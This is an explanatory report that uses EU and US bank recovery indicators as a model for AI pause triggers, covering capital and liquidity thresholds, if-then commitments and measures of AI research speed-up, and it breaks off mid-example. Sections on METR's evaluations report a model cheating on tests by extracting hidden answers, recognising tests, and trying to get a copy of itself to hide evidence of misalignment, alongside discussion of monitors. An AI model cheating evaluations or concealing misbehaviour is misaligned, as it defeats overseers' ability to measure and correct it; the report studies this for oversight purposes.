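# Bank recovery plan indicators as a model for AI pause triggers

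## What bank recovery indicators and AI pause triggers are

A bank recovery indicator is a measure of a bank's condition, such as its capital or cash, with a threshold that the bank has chosen in advance. When the measure crosses the threshold, the bank's management has to review the situation and decide whether to use one of the rescue options it has already prepared. Banks in the European Union keep a set of these indicators in their recovery plans, which describe how each bank would restore its finances under severe stress while it is still running itself.

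An AI pause trigger would apply the same idea to AI development. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, would pick an indicator and a threshold and tie them in advance to halting training, internal use or release, or to withdrawing a model that customers already have.

Bank regulation is a natural place to look for a model for AI pause triggers, because bank supervisors have worked for more than a decade on a problem that AI developers share. Acting early is expensive, the evidence at that point is usually ambiguous, and the managers who would have to act have strong reasons to wait for more. Setting a threshold in advance lets a firm settle part of the question of when to act before it is under pressure. How much it settles depends on what a breach obliges the firm to do, and bank rules require less than an outsider might expect.

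### Recovery and resolution

Supervisors distinguish two stages of a bank's trouble, recovery and resolution. In recovery, the bank's own managers try to restore its finances by raising capital, selling a business or shrinking the balance sheet. In resolution, the authorities take over a failing bank and may sell it, split it up or impose losses on its shareholders and creditors.

The boundary between the two is a matter of judgment. The Federal Reserve's *Consolidated Recovery Planning for Certain Large Domestic Bank Holding Companies* (2014), a supervisory letter known as SR 14-8, defines a firm as in recovery when it faces considerable financial distress, or probably soon will, but could reasonably return to strength if it acted in time. Bankruptcy or resolution must not yet be imminent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, used the word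 slightly differently in the proposal for its own guidelines (OCC, 2016). There, recovery is the action a bank takes to remain a going concern, rather than a condition the bank is in. Both agencies leave it to the bank to act first, and neither accepts a plan that relies on extraordinary government support.

The rescue measures are called recovery options. For each one, the Federal Reserve expects a plan to list the senior executives in charge, the time needed and the obstacles. It also expects the firm to respond through its internal governance before supervisors impose remedies. Recovery indicators are meant to prompt that response early enough for the options to work.

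An AI developer that halts its own training run is doing something like what a bank does in recovery. But AI does not yet have anything like a resolution authority, ready to take over a developer that fails to halt, so a developer's trigger has weaker backing than a bank's.

### Capital, buffers and liquidity

The Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio is one of three figures that recur in discussions of bank indicators. It is a bank's best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, divided by its risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. A bank with €12 billion of such capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a CET1 ratio of 12%. EU law sets a general minimum of 4.5%, and supervisors add their own requirements for individual banks.

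Capital buffers sit on top of the minimum. The most basic one is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, which brings the example bank's line to 7%. A bank that dips into its buffers can stay open, but it faces limits on dividends and bonuses. Suppose the example bank has set its recovery indicator at 8.5% and then loses €4 billion, which lowers its ratio to 8%. It has breached its indicator, but it is still one percentage point above its buffers and has broken no rule.

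The Liquidity Coverage Ratio concerns cash instead of losses. It divides the assets a bank can sell quickly, such as government bonds, by the net cash the bank would expect to pay out over 30 days of stress. The legal minimum is 100%. A bank with €20 billion of such assets and €16 billion of expected net outflows has a ratio of 125%. If depositors withdraw €3 billion and the estimate of further outflows stays the same, the ratio falls to about 106%. This would breach a recovery threshold of 110%, but again the bank would not have broken the law.

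The gap between the threshold and the legal minimum is deliberate. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for EU bank supervision, tells banks in its *Guidelines on recovery plan indicators under Article 9 of Directive 2014/59/EU* (2021) to set capital thresholds above the levels at which supervisors can intervene, and generally above the buffers as well. It also asks for a "traffic light approach", which warns management when a threshold is getting close. The example bank might set an amber light at 9.5%. A measure that gives this kind of warning is an early-warning indicator. It moves before the recovery indicator does, so that management can prepare.

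AI developers have no measure as well established as the CET1 ratio, which EU law defines and every EU supervisor interprets the same way. They would have to base their indicators on test results and incident records whose meaning is still disputed.

### The European legal basis

Article 9 of the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, an EU law of May 2014, requires banks to keep recovery indicators. Under Article 9(1), each bank's recovery plan should include a framework of indicators that identifies the points at which escalation begins. Escalation means reporting a breach, within a set time, to the people entitled to decide. Article 9(2) left the details to the EBA.

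The EBA issued its first guidelines in May 2015. On 9 November 2021 it published a replacement, EBA/GL/2021/11, which has applied since 14 February 2022 and keeps most of the 2015 content. In 2020 the EBA had surveyed supervisors about how the indicators performed during the Covid-19 outbreak and in earlier crises at individual banks. It concluded that the main gaps were in how banks set thresholds and what they did after a breach.

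Under the current guidelines, a bank must have indicators for capital, liquidity, profitability and asset quality. It must also have market-based and macroeconomic indicators, unless it can satisfy its supervisor that these are irrelevant to a bank of its kind. The EBA sets a minimum list of indicators for each category, but a bank may omit individual ones if it can justify doing so. The bank sets its own thresholds, explains them to the supervisor and reviews them at least once a year.

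The guidelines are less binding than the directive. Banks and national supervisors "must make every effort to comply" with them. Each supervisor must tell the EBA whether it complies or intends to comply, and it can decline if it gives its reasons.

After a breach, the bank has one business day to alert its management body and at most one more to notify the supervisor. Management must then assess the situation, decide whether to act and report the decision. If the bank decides not to act, it must give the supervisor a reasoned explanation. The EBA stresses that a breach does not activate any recovery option by itself and that the bank has "full discretion" over whether to act. The definition of an indicator also reflects this discretion, since indicators mark the points at which actions from the plan "may be taken". The EBA wants a breach to make management think rather than to force action,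 because some breaches reflect no real deterioration.

European bank recovery indicators are what this report calls advisory triggers. When one is breached, the firm must decide whether to act, but it need not act. An automatic trigger is a threshold whose breach starts a prescribed action without a further decision.

### The American guidelines and their repeal

The United States built a similar system but has since removed much of it. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the 2008 crisis, covers resolution planning but does not specifically address recovery planning, so the agencies issued their own guidance.

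In September 2016 the OCC adopted recovery planning guidelines for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Each covered bank was to have indicators of severe stress (which the OCC called triggers), a range of credible options, an assessment of how each option would affect the bank, and escalation procedures. Under the OCC's original proposal, staff should always report a trigger to management or the board "for purposes of initiating a response". This wording emphasizes action a little more than the European wording does, but it leaves the choice of response just as open.

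If a bank fell short of these guidelines, the OCC could require it to submit a compliance plan within 30 days, then issue a public order, and fine the bank if it disobeyed the order. The OCC could choose whether to require the compliance plan because it had issued guidelines; under a regulation, it would have had to require one. The standards covered how a bank designed, reviewed and carried out its recovery plan, but did not fix in advance which option the bank had to use after a given breach.

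In December 2018 the OCC raised the asset threshold for recovery planning to $250 billion, reasoning that the largest and most interconnected banks would benefit most. In March 2023 several banks with more than $100 billion in assets failed after depositors withdrew uninsured money. The OCC (2024) responded by lowering the threshold to $100 billion from January 2025 and telling banks to test their plans at least once a year.

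The same amendment clarified the place of non-financial risk in recovery plans, which had been awkward from the start. In 2016 the OCC removed the word "operational" from its definition of a recovery plan after a commenter pointed out that banks deal with cyberattacks and natural disasters in other plans. This limits the model's use for AI, because nearly everything that would make an AI developer pause is operational in the OCC's sense.

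The amended guidelines lasted little more than a year. The OCC proposed their repeal in November 2025 and issued the final rule on 31 March 2026, effective 1 May. In the Federal Register (2026), it mainly cited cost and doubts that such plans help in a real crisis. In a bulletin issued with the rule, the OCC (2026) also withdrew the "Recovery Planning" booklet from its handbook. OCC examiners no longer look for recovery plans, though banks may still keep them.

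### What is left in the United States

The Federal Reserve's letter SR 14-8 remains in effect. The Federal Reserve issued it in September 2014, two years before the OCC guidelines, and still listed it in its index of supervisory letters in July 2026. The last revision, on 1 October 2025, only removed references to reputational risk. Under the letter, a recovery plan should describe the triggers that indicate when a firm enters recovery and the procedures for taking the matter to senior management and the board.

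The letter covers only eight companies: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo. A national bank with $150 billion in assets whose parent is not one of the eight now falls under neither the letter nor the OCC guidelines, although banks of about that size prompted the 2024 expansion of those guidelines.

Contingency funding plans, which set out where a bank would get cash if its usual sources failed, cover more institutions. The OCC expects every bank it supervises to have one, under a joint policy statement that the banking agencies issued in 2010 and supplemented in July 2023. During the repeal, the OCC asked whether to make this expectation a regulation and decided not to for the time being. Large bank holding companies are already bound by the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, which, as printed in the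 Code of Federal Regulations (2018), requires the board's risk committee to approve the contingency funding plan at least once a year.

The OCC still recommends early-warning indicators for spotting a funding crisis. Its September 2024 slides on liquidity risk give social media indicators and intraday monitoring as examples (OCC, 2024). These examples suggest that the OCC now thinks a bank can lose its deposits quickly.

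Resolution planning also continues. In late September, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation published feedback on plans that banks had submitted in October 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026). The United States has thus kept much of its planning for a large bank's failure but dropped a good part of its guidance on how a bank should avoid failure.

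### If-then commitments

AI developers set thresholds through if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a stated capability or risk is found. The practice took shape in September 2023, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy tied levels of model capability to the safeguards the company would need before going further. At the time, the evaluation group now called METR was urging the whole industry to adopt similar policies. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks with risk thresholds, and that they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Later that year, Holden Karnofsky described the general idea in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, using the name "if-then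 commitments".

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most such risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

These commitments usually call for a safeguard and only sometimes for a pause. Bengio and colleagues describe how several companies released models in 2025 with additional protections because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out a danger is a lower bar for action than having proof of it. A pause trigger is the narrower case in which the stated action is to stop.

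### Four kinds of pause

"Pause" can mean four different things, and a developer can do any one of them without the others.

Pausing training stops the computation that changes the model. The last saved copy can still run, so this kind of pause limits what the next version will be able to do but does not make the current one less capable.

During a pause of internal use, the developer's staff and any automated systems working on their behalf stop running the model. Customers might not notice. This is the relevant measure when the concern is how the model behaves inside the company's systems, and it is most disruptive where the company relies on the model for daily engineering.

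Holding back a release keeps a finished model from customers. It is probably the easiest of the four to carry out because nobody outside the company depends on the model yet, although a rival may get to market first. The company can still use the model heavily in-house, and someone who reads only a headline about the delay would not know that.

Withdrawal takes away a model that people already use, so products that depend on it may stop working. It is also the only one of the four that can become impossible. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the model), it cannot recall the copies other people hold.

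A company that promises only to "pause" has left most of the decision for later. Bank plans are better on this point because they give each recovery option its own entry, with named executives and a timetable.

On paper, an AI pause trigger commits a developer to more than a recovery indicator commits a bank to. A bank that breaches its CET1 indicator has to consider selling a business, but may decide not to. A developer that has written "if we find this capability, we will stop" has committed to a specific action. But the bank's supervisor will hear of the breach within two business days and ask for reasons, while in most places the developer has made the promise only to itself, in a document it can rewrite. This raises the question of whether an indicator can bind a developer to act, when a bank's indicator only requires it to make a decision.

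## Choosing what to measure

A trigger can bind a developer only if its indicator moves early enough to leave time for action and people who look at the same evidence agree on the reading. Few bank indicators do both well, so the EBA requires banks to track several kinds and combine slow but dependable figures, such as capital, with faster, noisier ones.

### The EBA's six categories

The minimum list in the EBA's guidelines has 17 indicators. The EBA comments directly on speed only for capital. The other entries in the last column follow from how banks and markets produce each figure.

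| Category | Indicators on the minimum list | What they detect | How fast they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | CET1 ratio; total capital ratio; leverage ratio; MREL and TLAC | Losses eating into the funds that absorb them; rising debt | Late |
| Liquidity | Liquidity Coverage Ratio; Net Stable Funding Ratio; unencumbered assets that the central bank accepts; liquidity position | A shortage of cash or of dependable funding | Early, within days in a run on deposits |
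| Profitability | Return on assets or on equity; significant operational losses | Falling income that will later reduce capital | Before capital, but only as often as the bank closes its accounts |
| Asset quality | Growth of non-performing loans; provisions as a share of those loans | Borrowers who have stopped paying | Usually before capital, but after the borrowers are in trouble |
| Market-based | Rating downgrade or negative review; CDS spread; share price | Investors' fears about the bank | Early for prices, later for ratings |
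| Macroeconomic | Changes in GDP; CDS on governments | A worsening economy where the bank does business | Late for GDP, early for CDS |

The total capital ratio adds lower-quality capital to CET1. The leverage ratio leaves out the risk weights, so a bank cannot look strong just because it classes its assets as safe. The Net Stable Funding Ratio compares a bank's dependable funding with the amount it needs over a year. Unencumbered assets are those the bank has not pledged to a lender. A credit default swap (CDS) insures an investor against a borrower's default. Its price, the spread, rises when investors think default is more likely.

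Capital is a late indicator because a loss reduces it only once the bank has recorded the loss. Suppose the example bank, with a CET1 ratio of 12% and a recovery threshold of 8.5%, starts to lose €1 billion a quarter. It would not breach the threshold until the end of the fourth quarter. Capital can also take a long time to rebuild, especially if the bank has to raise it when investors are nervous. The EBA suggests that banks project their capital to make up for this. After the first bad quarter, a projection would show the example bank's breach nine months before it happened.

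Liquidity and market-price indicators move sooner than accounting measures, because depositors can withdraw money and investors can sell shares on a rumor, long before an accountant confirms a loss. These indicators also give more false alarms, since a bank's shares may simply fall with the rest of the market. A false alarm does little harm to a European bank, because a breach does not oblige it to act. It would do much more harm to an AI developer that tied a halt in training to an equally volatile measure.

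Only one indicator on the list, "significant operational losses", covers the sort of trouble an AI developer is likely to have. It includes fraud, misconduct and similar events. The EBA classes it as a profitability indicator because recovery plans deal with damage to the bank's finances, and that damage appears in the accounts only after the event is over.

### Dropping and adding indicators

To leave out a listed indicator, a bank must convince its supervisor that the indicator is irrelevant to the bank's legal structure, risk profile, size or complexity, or that market conditions make it unusable. The bank must then replace it, where possible, with a more relevant indicator from the same category.

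A similar rule would be useful for AI because capability tests saturate, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate more capable models from less capable ones. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the company's risk assessment, reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less conviction. Under a rule like the EBA's, a developer that wanted to retire such a test would have to find a harder one for the same danger or explain to someone outside the company why it could not.

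The EBA's list has changed with experience. In 2021 it added three entries, counting MREL and TLAC as one. MREL and TLAC measure the capital and debt available to absorb losses in resolution, and after the first list came out in 2015, authorities had set binding MREL targets for every bank that needed one. The EBA added unencumbered assets because recent crises had shown the value of knowing what a bank can still pledge to the central bank. It added the liquidity position to capture other sources of cash, such as committed credit lines.

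The EBA removed one entry, the cost of wholesale funding, which is what a bank pays to borrow from investors and other financial firms. Many banks lack access to such funding or do not rely on it heavily. The EBA moved the entry to an optional list because a rise in this cost can still signal stress at banks that rely on it.

### Working back from failure

A common list cannot capture every weakness peculiar to one bank. To find those weaknesses, the OCC (2016), in its final guidelines, had each bank design scenarios severe enough to threaten its critical operations, or to make it fail unless it used a recovery option in time. The bank would then base triggers on the vulnerabilities these scenarios exposed. A bank that relied on a few very large depositors, for example, would learn to monitor those depositors as well as its overall liquidity ratio.

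This method transfers to AI more easily than the list does. A developer whose staff use a model all day to write and run code might imagine that the model disables part of the company's monitoring and plants flaws in the code for its successor, and that nobody notices for a month. The developer would then ask what it could have measured to catch the problem earlier, such as the number of times the model tried to get around access restrictions or the share of its actions that no monitor reviewed. In another scenario, AI speeds up research so much that a new model is ready before its safeguards are. The developer would then want to track the pace of research and how long it takes to build and test a safeguard.

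Banks can draw on many past failures for their scenarios, whereas an AI developer has to imagine most of its own. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reports that some critics want developers' frameworks to set out the causal pathways to catastrophe. Developers would have to imagine scenarios in much the same way to do this.

### What an AI developer could measure

Frontier safety frameworks mostly use capability levels as a proxy for risk. Pistillo proposes that developers instead track "precursory capabilities" as early-warning indicators. These are the component skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Developers could also measure things other than capabilities.

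| AI indicator | Nearest bank measure | Who measures it | How often | Leads or lags the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Asset quality, as a measure of risk taken on | Developers; outside evaluators by agreement | Mostly around major releases | Leads, if the test covers precursor skills |
| Safeguard indicators, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks | Capital and liquidity, as measures of protection | Mainly developers | Could be continuous; public reporting is occasional | Leads, because a weakness can appear before anyone exploits it |
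| Incidents and near misses | Significant operational losses | Developers; sometimes the people affected | As they occur | Incidents lag; near misses can lead |
| How well others can monitor a model's reasoning | None | Developers and outside evaluators, still experimentally | No regular schedule | Leads, because a decline makes later incidents harder to detect |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | The pace at which a bank's finances deteriorate | Developers; outside evaluators with access to internal data | In occasional reports | Leads, because it indicates how soon other readings will be out of date |
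| Outside signals, such as independent reviews | Market prices | Evaluators, researchers, customers, journalists | Irregularly | Often lags, because outsiders seldom see unreleased models |

Bank supervisors get readings far more regularly than people overseeing AI companies do. An EU supervisor can ask a bank for its full set of indicators every month, and more often in a crisis. The Anthropic report that ai.rud.is discusses covered six months. METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, ran a pilot assessment inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives an assessment window of only one month.

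Capability tests, which measure how dangerous a model is, should be paired with safeguard indicators, which measure how well protections work. Bank ratios such as the CET1 ratio combine risk and protection in one number. AI has no common unit for the two, so a developer would have to watch both measures and respond if danger rose or protection weakened.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule of this kind. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he wants to block models that reach capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This covers a model that becomes more dangerous while its protections stay the same, but protections can also fail without any change in the model. ai.rud.is describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. A capability test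 would not have revealed the gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. After disclosing it, the company took a more serious view of one category of chemical and biological risk.

The reliability of a developer's incident records depends partly on how well others can monitor its models' reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another model can check those steps for signs of a hidden aim. In an experiment summarized in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one model reviewed another's actions to detect whether it was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. METR examined how detection varied with the relative strength of the two models and with access to the reviewed model's reasoning. If detection got worse from one generation of models to the next, a low incident count would be weaker evidence that few incidents had occurred.

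AI pause triggers have no good equivalent to the market prices used as indicators for banks. Investors who fear a bank will fail sell its shares, because they would bear the loss. An AI developer's shareholders would bear only part of the harm from a dangerous model, and they may profit from rapid development. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a delay in training, WPXI reports. One day's trading is not enough to establish why they rose, but that price would be hard to use as a measure of danger.

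Independent reviews come closer to a market indicator such as a bank's share price, but they depend on the company's cooperation, whereas traders can sell a bank's shares without its permission. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

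### One model, three readings

Pistillo cites a useful test for an indicator from a UK government recommendation: several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met the threshold. METR (2026) found this difficult when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

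GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The model's result depended on how METR scored such attempts.

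| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a developer had set a pause trigger at 60 hours, the model would be well below it on METR's standard method and above it on the other two. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure whether the model can do the task as set. But a model that breaks into the test environment has also shown a skill, perhaps one that matters more for a decision to pause. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids having to decide how to score them, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

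METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of competing models. Weighing several kinds of evidence is a reasonable way to reach a judgment, and a bank's management would also look at several indicators after a breach, but this method would not work for an automatic trigger, which needs a single reading.

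A developer could fix the scoring rule in advance and treat the rate of cheating as a separate indicator. That indicator would have given a clear warning about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR believes that prompts and task instructions also affect how often models cheat, so the developer would have to keep those constant too.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Research speed-up is even harder to measure. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, the company published a system card, or report on a model's tests and risks, for Claude Opus 5.5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the card's estimate of the speed-up as at least 1.5 times. In November, METR completed an outside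 review and found that development was happening "about twice as quickly" as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report on WPXI.

In its August statement, Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead compares the recent improvement of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks with their improvement between March 2024 and October 2025. The doubling it reports therefore includes the effect of anything that changed at the company, not just its use of AI.

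METR also estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A rough calculation shows how both claims could be true. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. The speed-up from AI would then be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. This assumes that AI gave no help in the earlier period. If it did, the speed-up would be larger.

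The difference in definitions does not settle the dispute, because Anthropic was less sure in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the unpublished version of the August report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

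METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. A threshold of 2 would fall in the middle of these estimates.

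The measured speed-up also depends on which models are included. Infobae reports that Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. An indicator that counted only released models would miss the latest progress inside the company. The index also favors tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), for example, describes a small set of real software tasks on which an AI agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed human review.

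Employees report much larger numbers. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the polls little weight. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey. Part of the difficulty is that working faster does not always produce equally more value. In a separate survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value because people may use AI to do extra tasks that were not worth doing before.

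Other methods also have problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if code quality had not changed. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. METR (2026) found that its own controlled experiment was missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, because they were reluctant to do those tasks without it. The experiment therefore probably underestimated the benefit.

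Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Banks also have secrets, but they must show their indicators to a supervisor. If an AI developer had to do the same, a supervisor could check the figures without publishing them.

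To use research speed-up as an indicator, the developer would have to specify what is being compared, which models are included and how to account for causes other than AI. Given the present uncertainty, research speed-up is better suited to triggering an early warning than an automatic pause.

### When models recognize a test

A capability test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. This makes a reassuring result less convincing, though it does not prove that the model hid any abilities.

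METR had looked for deliberate underperformance a year earlier, when it examined the reasoning of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence in its measurements, but METR expected that the same approach would need considerably more work before it could be used on more capable models.

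Incident records are also harder to interpret when models can recognize tests. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behavior at odds with its developer's intentions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected such overt misconduct. If a later model showed much less misbehavior, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A developer whose incident count fell would have to find out whether its model had improved or its monitoring had stopped working. METR argues that a conventional evaluation before release cannot answer this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

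## Setting the thresholds

A threshold is useful only if it leaves enough time for the response. A bank that needs four months to raise capital gains little from a warning that comes two months before it falls below its capital requirements. The EBA expanded its guidance on this point in 2021, after finding that banks' indicators often gave warning too late. The guidance prescribes hardly any figures. It mostly covers how a bank should choose its own, and that part carries over to AI fairly well.

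### What the EBA asks of banks

Capital thresholds should generally be set above the combined buffer requirement, the total of a bank's capital buffers. A bank that falls below this requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses and must submit a plan for restoring its capital, so by then it has less freedom to choose a remedy. A bank may set a threshold within the buffers only if its recovery plan shows that its options would still work with the buffers partly or wholly used up.

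A bank should set its thresholds for the Liquidity Coverage Ratio and the Net Stable Funding Ratio above the legal minimum of 100%, but the EBA does not say how far above. The bank bases the threshold for its broader liquidity position on its own estimate of the cash it could realistically raise.

Some banks objected to these rules during the consultation. They argued that buffers exist to be used in bad times and that graded warnings would alert managers early enough, even with a lower final threshold. The European Banking Federation (EBF) similarly wanted supervisors to judge how cautious a set of indicators is by its whole structure, not only by the final threshold.

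This is a fair point about managers, who will see an amber warning wherever the red threshold is set. But a bank has to notify its supervisor only when it breaches the red threshold, which is the recovery threshold, and it decides for itself what to do at amber. Lowering the red threshold therefore delays the notification. The EBA kept its rule and replied that a threshold above the buffers should not discourage a bank from using those buffers. An AI developer with several grades of internal alert would also have to choose which ones to report to outsiders.

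Paragraph 27 of the guidelines lists five factors that a bank should take into account:

- Overall recovery capacity, meaning how far all the bank's options together could restore its finances. A bank with few good options should set thresholds that it would breach earlier.
- The time and complexity of the options, including any approvals the bank needs from regulators in different countries.
- The stage of a crisis at which an option still works. Raising capital from investors gets harder as a bank approaches its capital requirement.
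- The pace of deterioration, which may be faster at a bank that depends on one line of business.
- The bank's own risk management, including its risk appetite, or how much risk it has decided to run. The EBA expects a bank to exceed those everyday limits before it reaches a recovery threshold.

The bank should also be able to demonstrate to its supervisor that a breach of each threshold would come early enough to be useful.

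### A worked example for a bank

In this invented example, a bank's CET1 requirement, including buffers, is 9.5%. In the severe scenario it has chosen to plan for, its CET1 ratio falls by 0.25 percentage points a month. Raising capital by selling shares would take four months, during which the ratio would fall by another 1.0 point. The bank adds a margin of 0.5 points in case losses are worse than expected or the sale takes longer.

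Threshold = 9.5 + (4 × 0.25) + 0.5 = 11.0%

If everything goes as planned, the new capital arrives when the ratio has fallen to 10.0%. The margin would cover either two more months of delay at the same rate of loss or faster losses of up to 0.375 points a month. It would not be enough at 0.5 points a month, because the ratio would drop to 9.0% before the capital arrived. A bank that thought such losses plausible would need a threshold of 12.0%.

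The other factors can also change the threshold. If investors would refuse to buy shares once the ratio fell below 10%, the bank should count up from 10% instead of 9.5%, which would give a threshold of 11.5%. An amber light half a percentage point above the threshold would give managers about two months' notice of a breach in the planned scenario.

Liquidity can run out much faster. A bank with a Liquidity Coverage Ratio threshold of 110% and expected net outflows of €16 billion has €1.6 billion more in liquid assets than the legal minimum when it breaches the threshold. If depositors withdraw €0.5 billion a day and the estimate of further outflows stays the same, that surplus lasts about three days, and the supervisor may not hear of the breach for the first two.

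### Levels and rates of change

A threshold based on a level can miss a fast decline. Suppose two banks each have a CET1 ratio of 12%, above their shared threshold of 11.0%. One has been at 12% for a year, while the other was at 13.5% three months ago and is losing half a point a month. The declining bank will reach 11.0% in two months and 9.5% three months later, so a four-month remedy started at the breach will come too late. If that bank also had an indicator for any fall of more than one point in a quarter, it would already have been warned, with five months left before it reached 9.5%.

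The EBA recommends indicators of this kind for detecting rapid deterioration. It also suggests monitoring the change in a measure when it is hard to define a single escalation point. This is usually so in AI, where nobody can name the exact test score at which a model becomes dangerous.

There is also some evidence that AI trends are easier to measure than AI levels. METR's time horizons depend on how long people need for each task, and those human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reanalyzed the data with this uncertainty included. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error. An error that lengthens every human time by the same proportion also lengthens every horizon by that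 proportion, so the doubling time stays the same.

The post leaves open the possibility that METR used stronger people on harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

A rate of change cannot fully replace a level, because steady growth would never breach a threshold for acceleration, however capable the models became. A developer would need a level to mark the danger and a rate to work out how far below that level to set the alert.

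### The same calculation for AI

Most of the EBA's factors have a fairly direct counterpart in AI. A developer with only one workable safeguard should set its alert earlier than a developer with several. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to set the threshold before the point of publication, because it cannot take the weights back. The remaining factors are how long the response takes and how fast capabilities grow.

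Suppose a developer decides that a safeguard, such as a system for monitoring its models' actions inside the company, must be ready before its models reach a 50% time horizon of 32 hours, meaning they succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 32 hours. Testing the model and building the safeguard takes six months.

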